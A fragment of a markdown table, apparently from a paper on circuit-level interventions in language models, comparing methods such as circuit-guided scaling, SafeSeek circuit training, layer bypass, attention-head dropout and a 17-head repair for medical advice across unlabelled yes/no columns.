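| Circuit-guided scaling | Only among located groups | No, only removal | Yes | Yes | No |
| SafeSeek circuit training | No, only LoRA | No | No | No | No |
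| Layer bypass | Only attention blocks | No | No | No, only 100 harmless prompts | No |
| Attention-head dropout | No, used in every layer | Not applicable | Not specified | Yes | No |
| 17-head repair (medical advice) | Yes, 200 components singly | Yes, multiple-choice only | Not applicable | No | Yes, rank correlation −0.17 |
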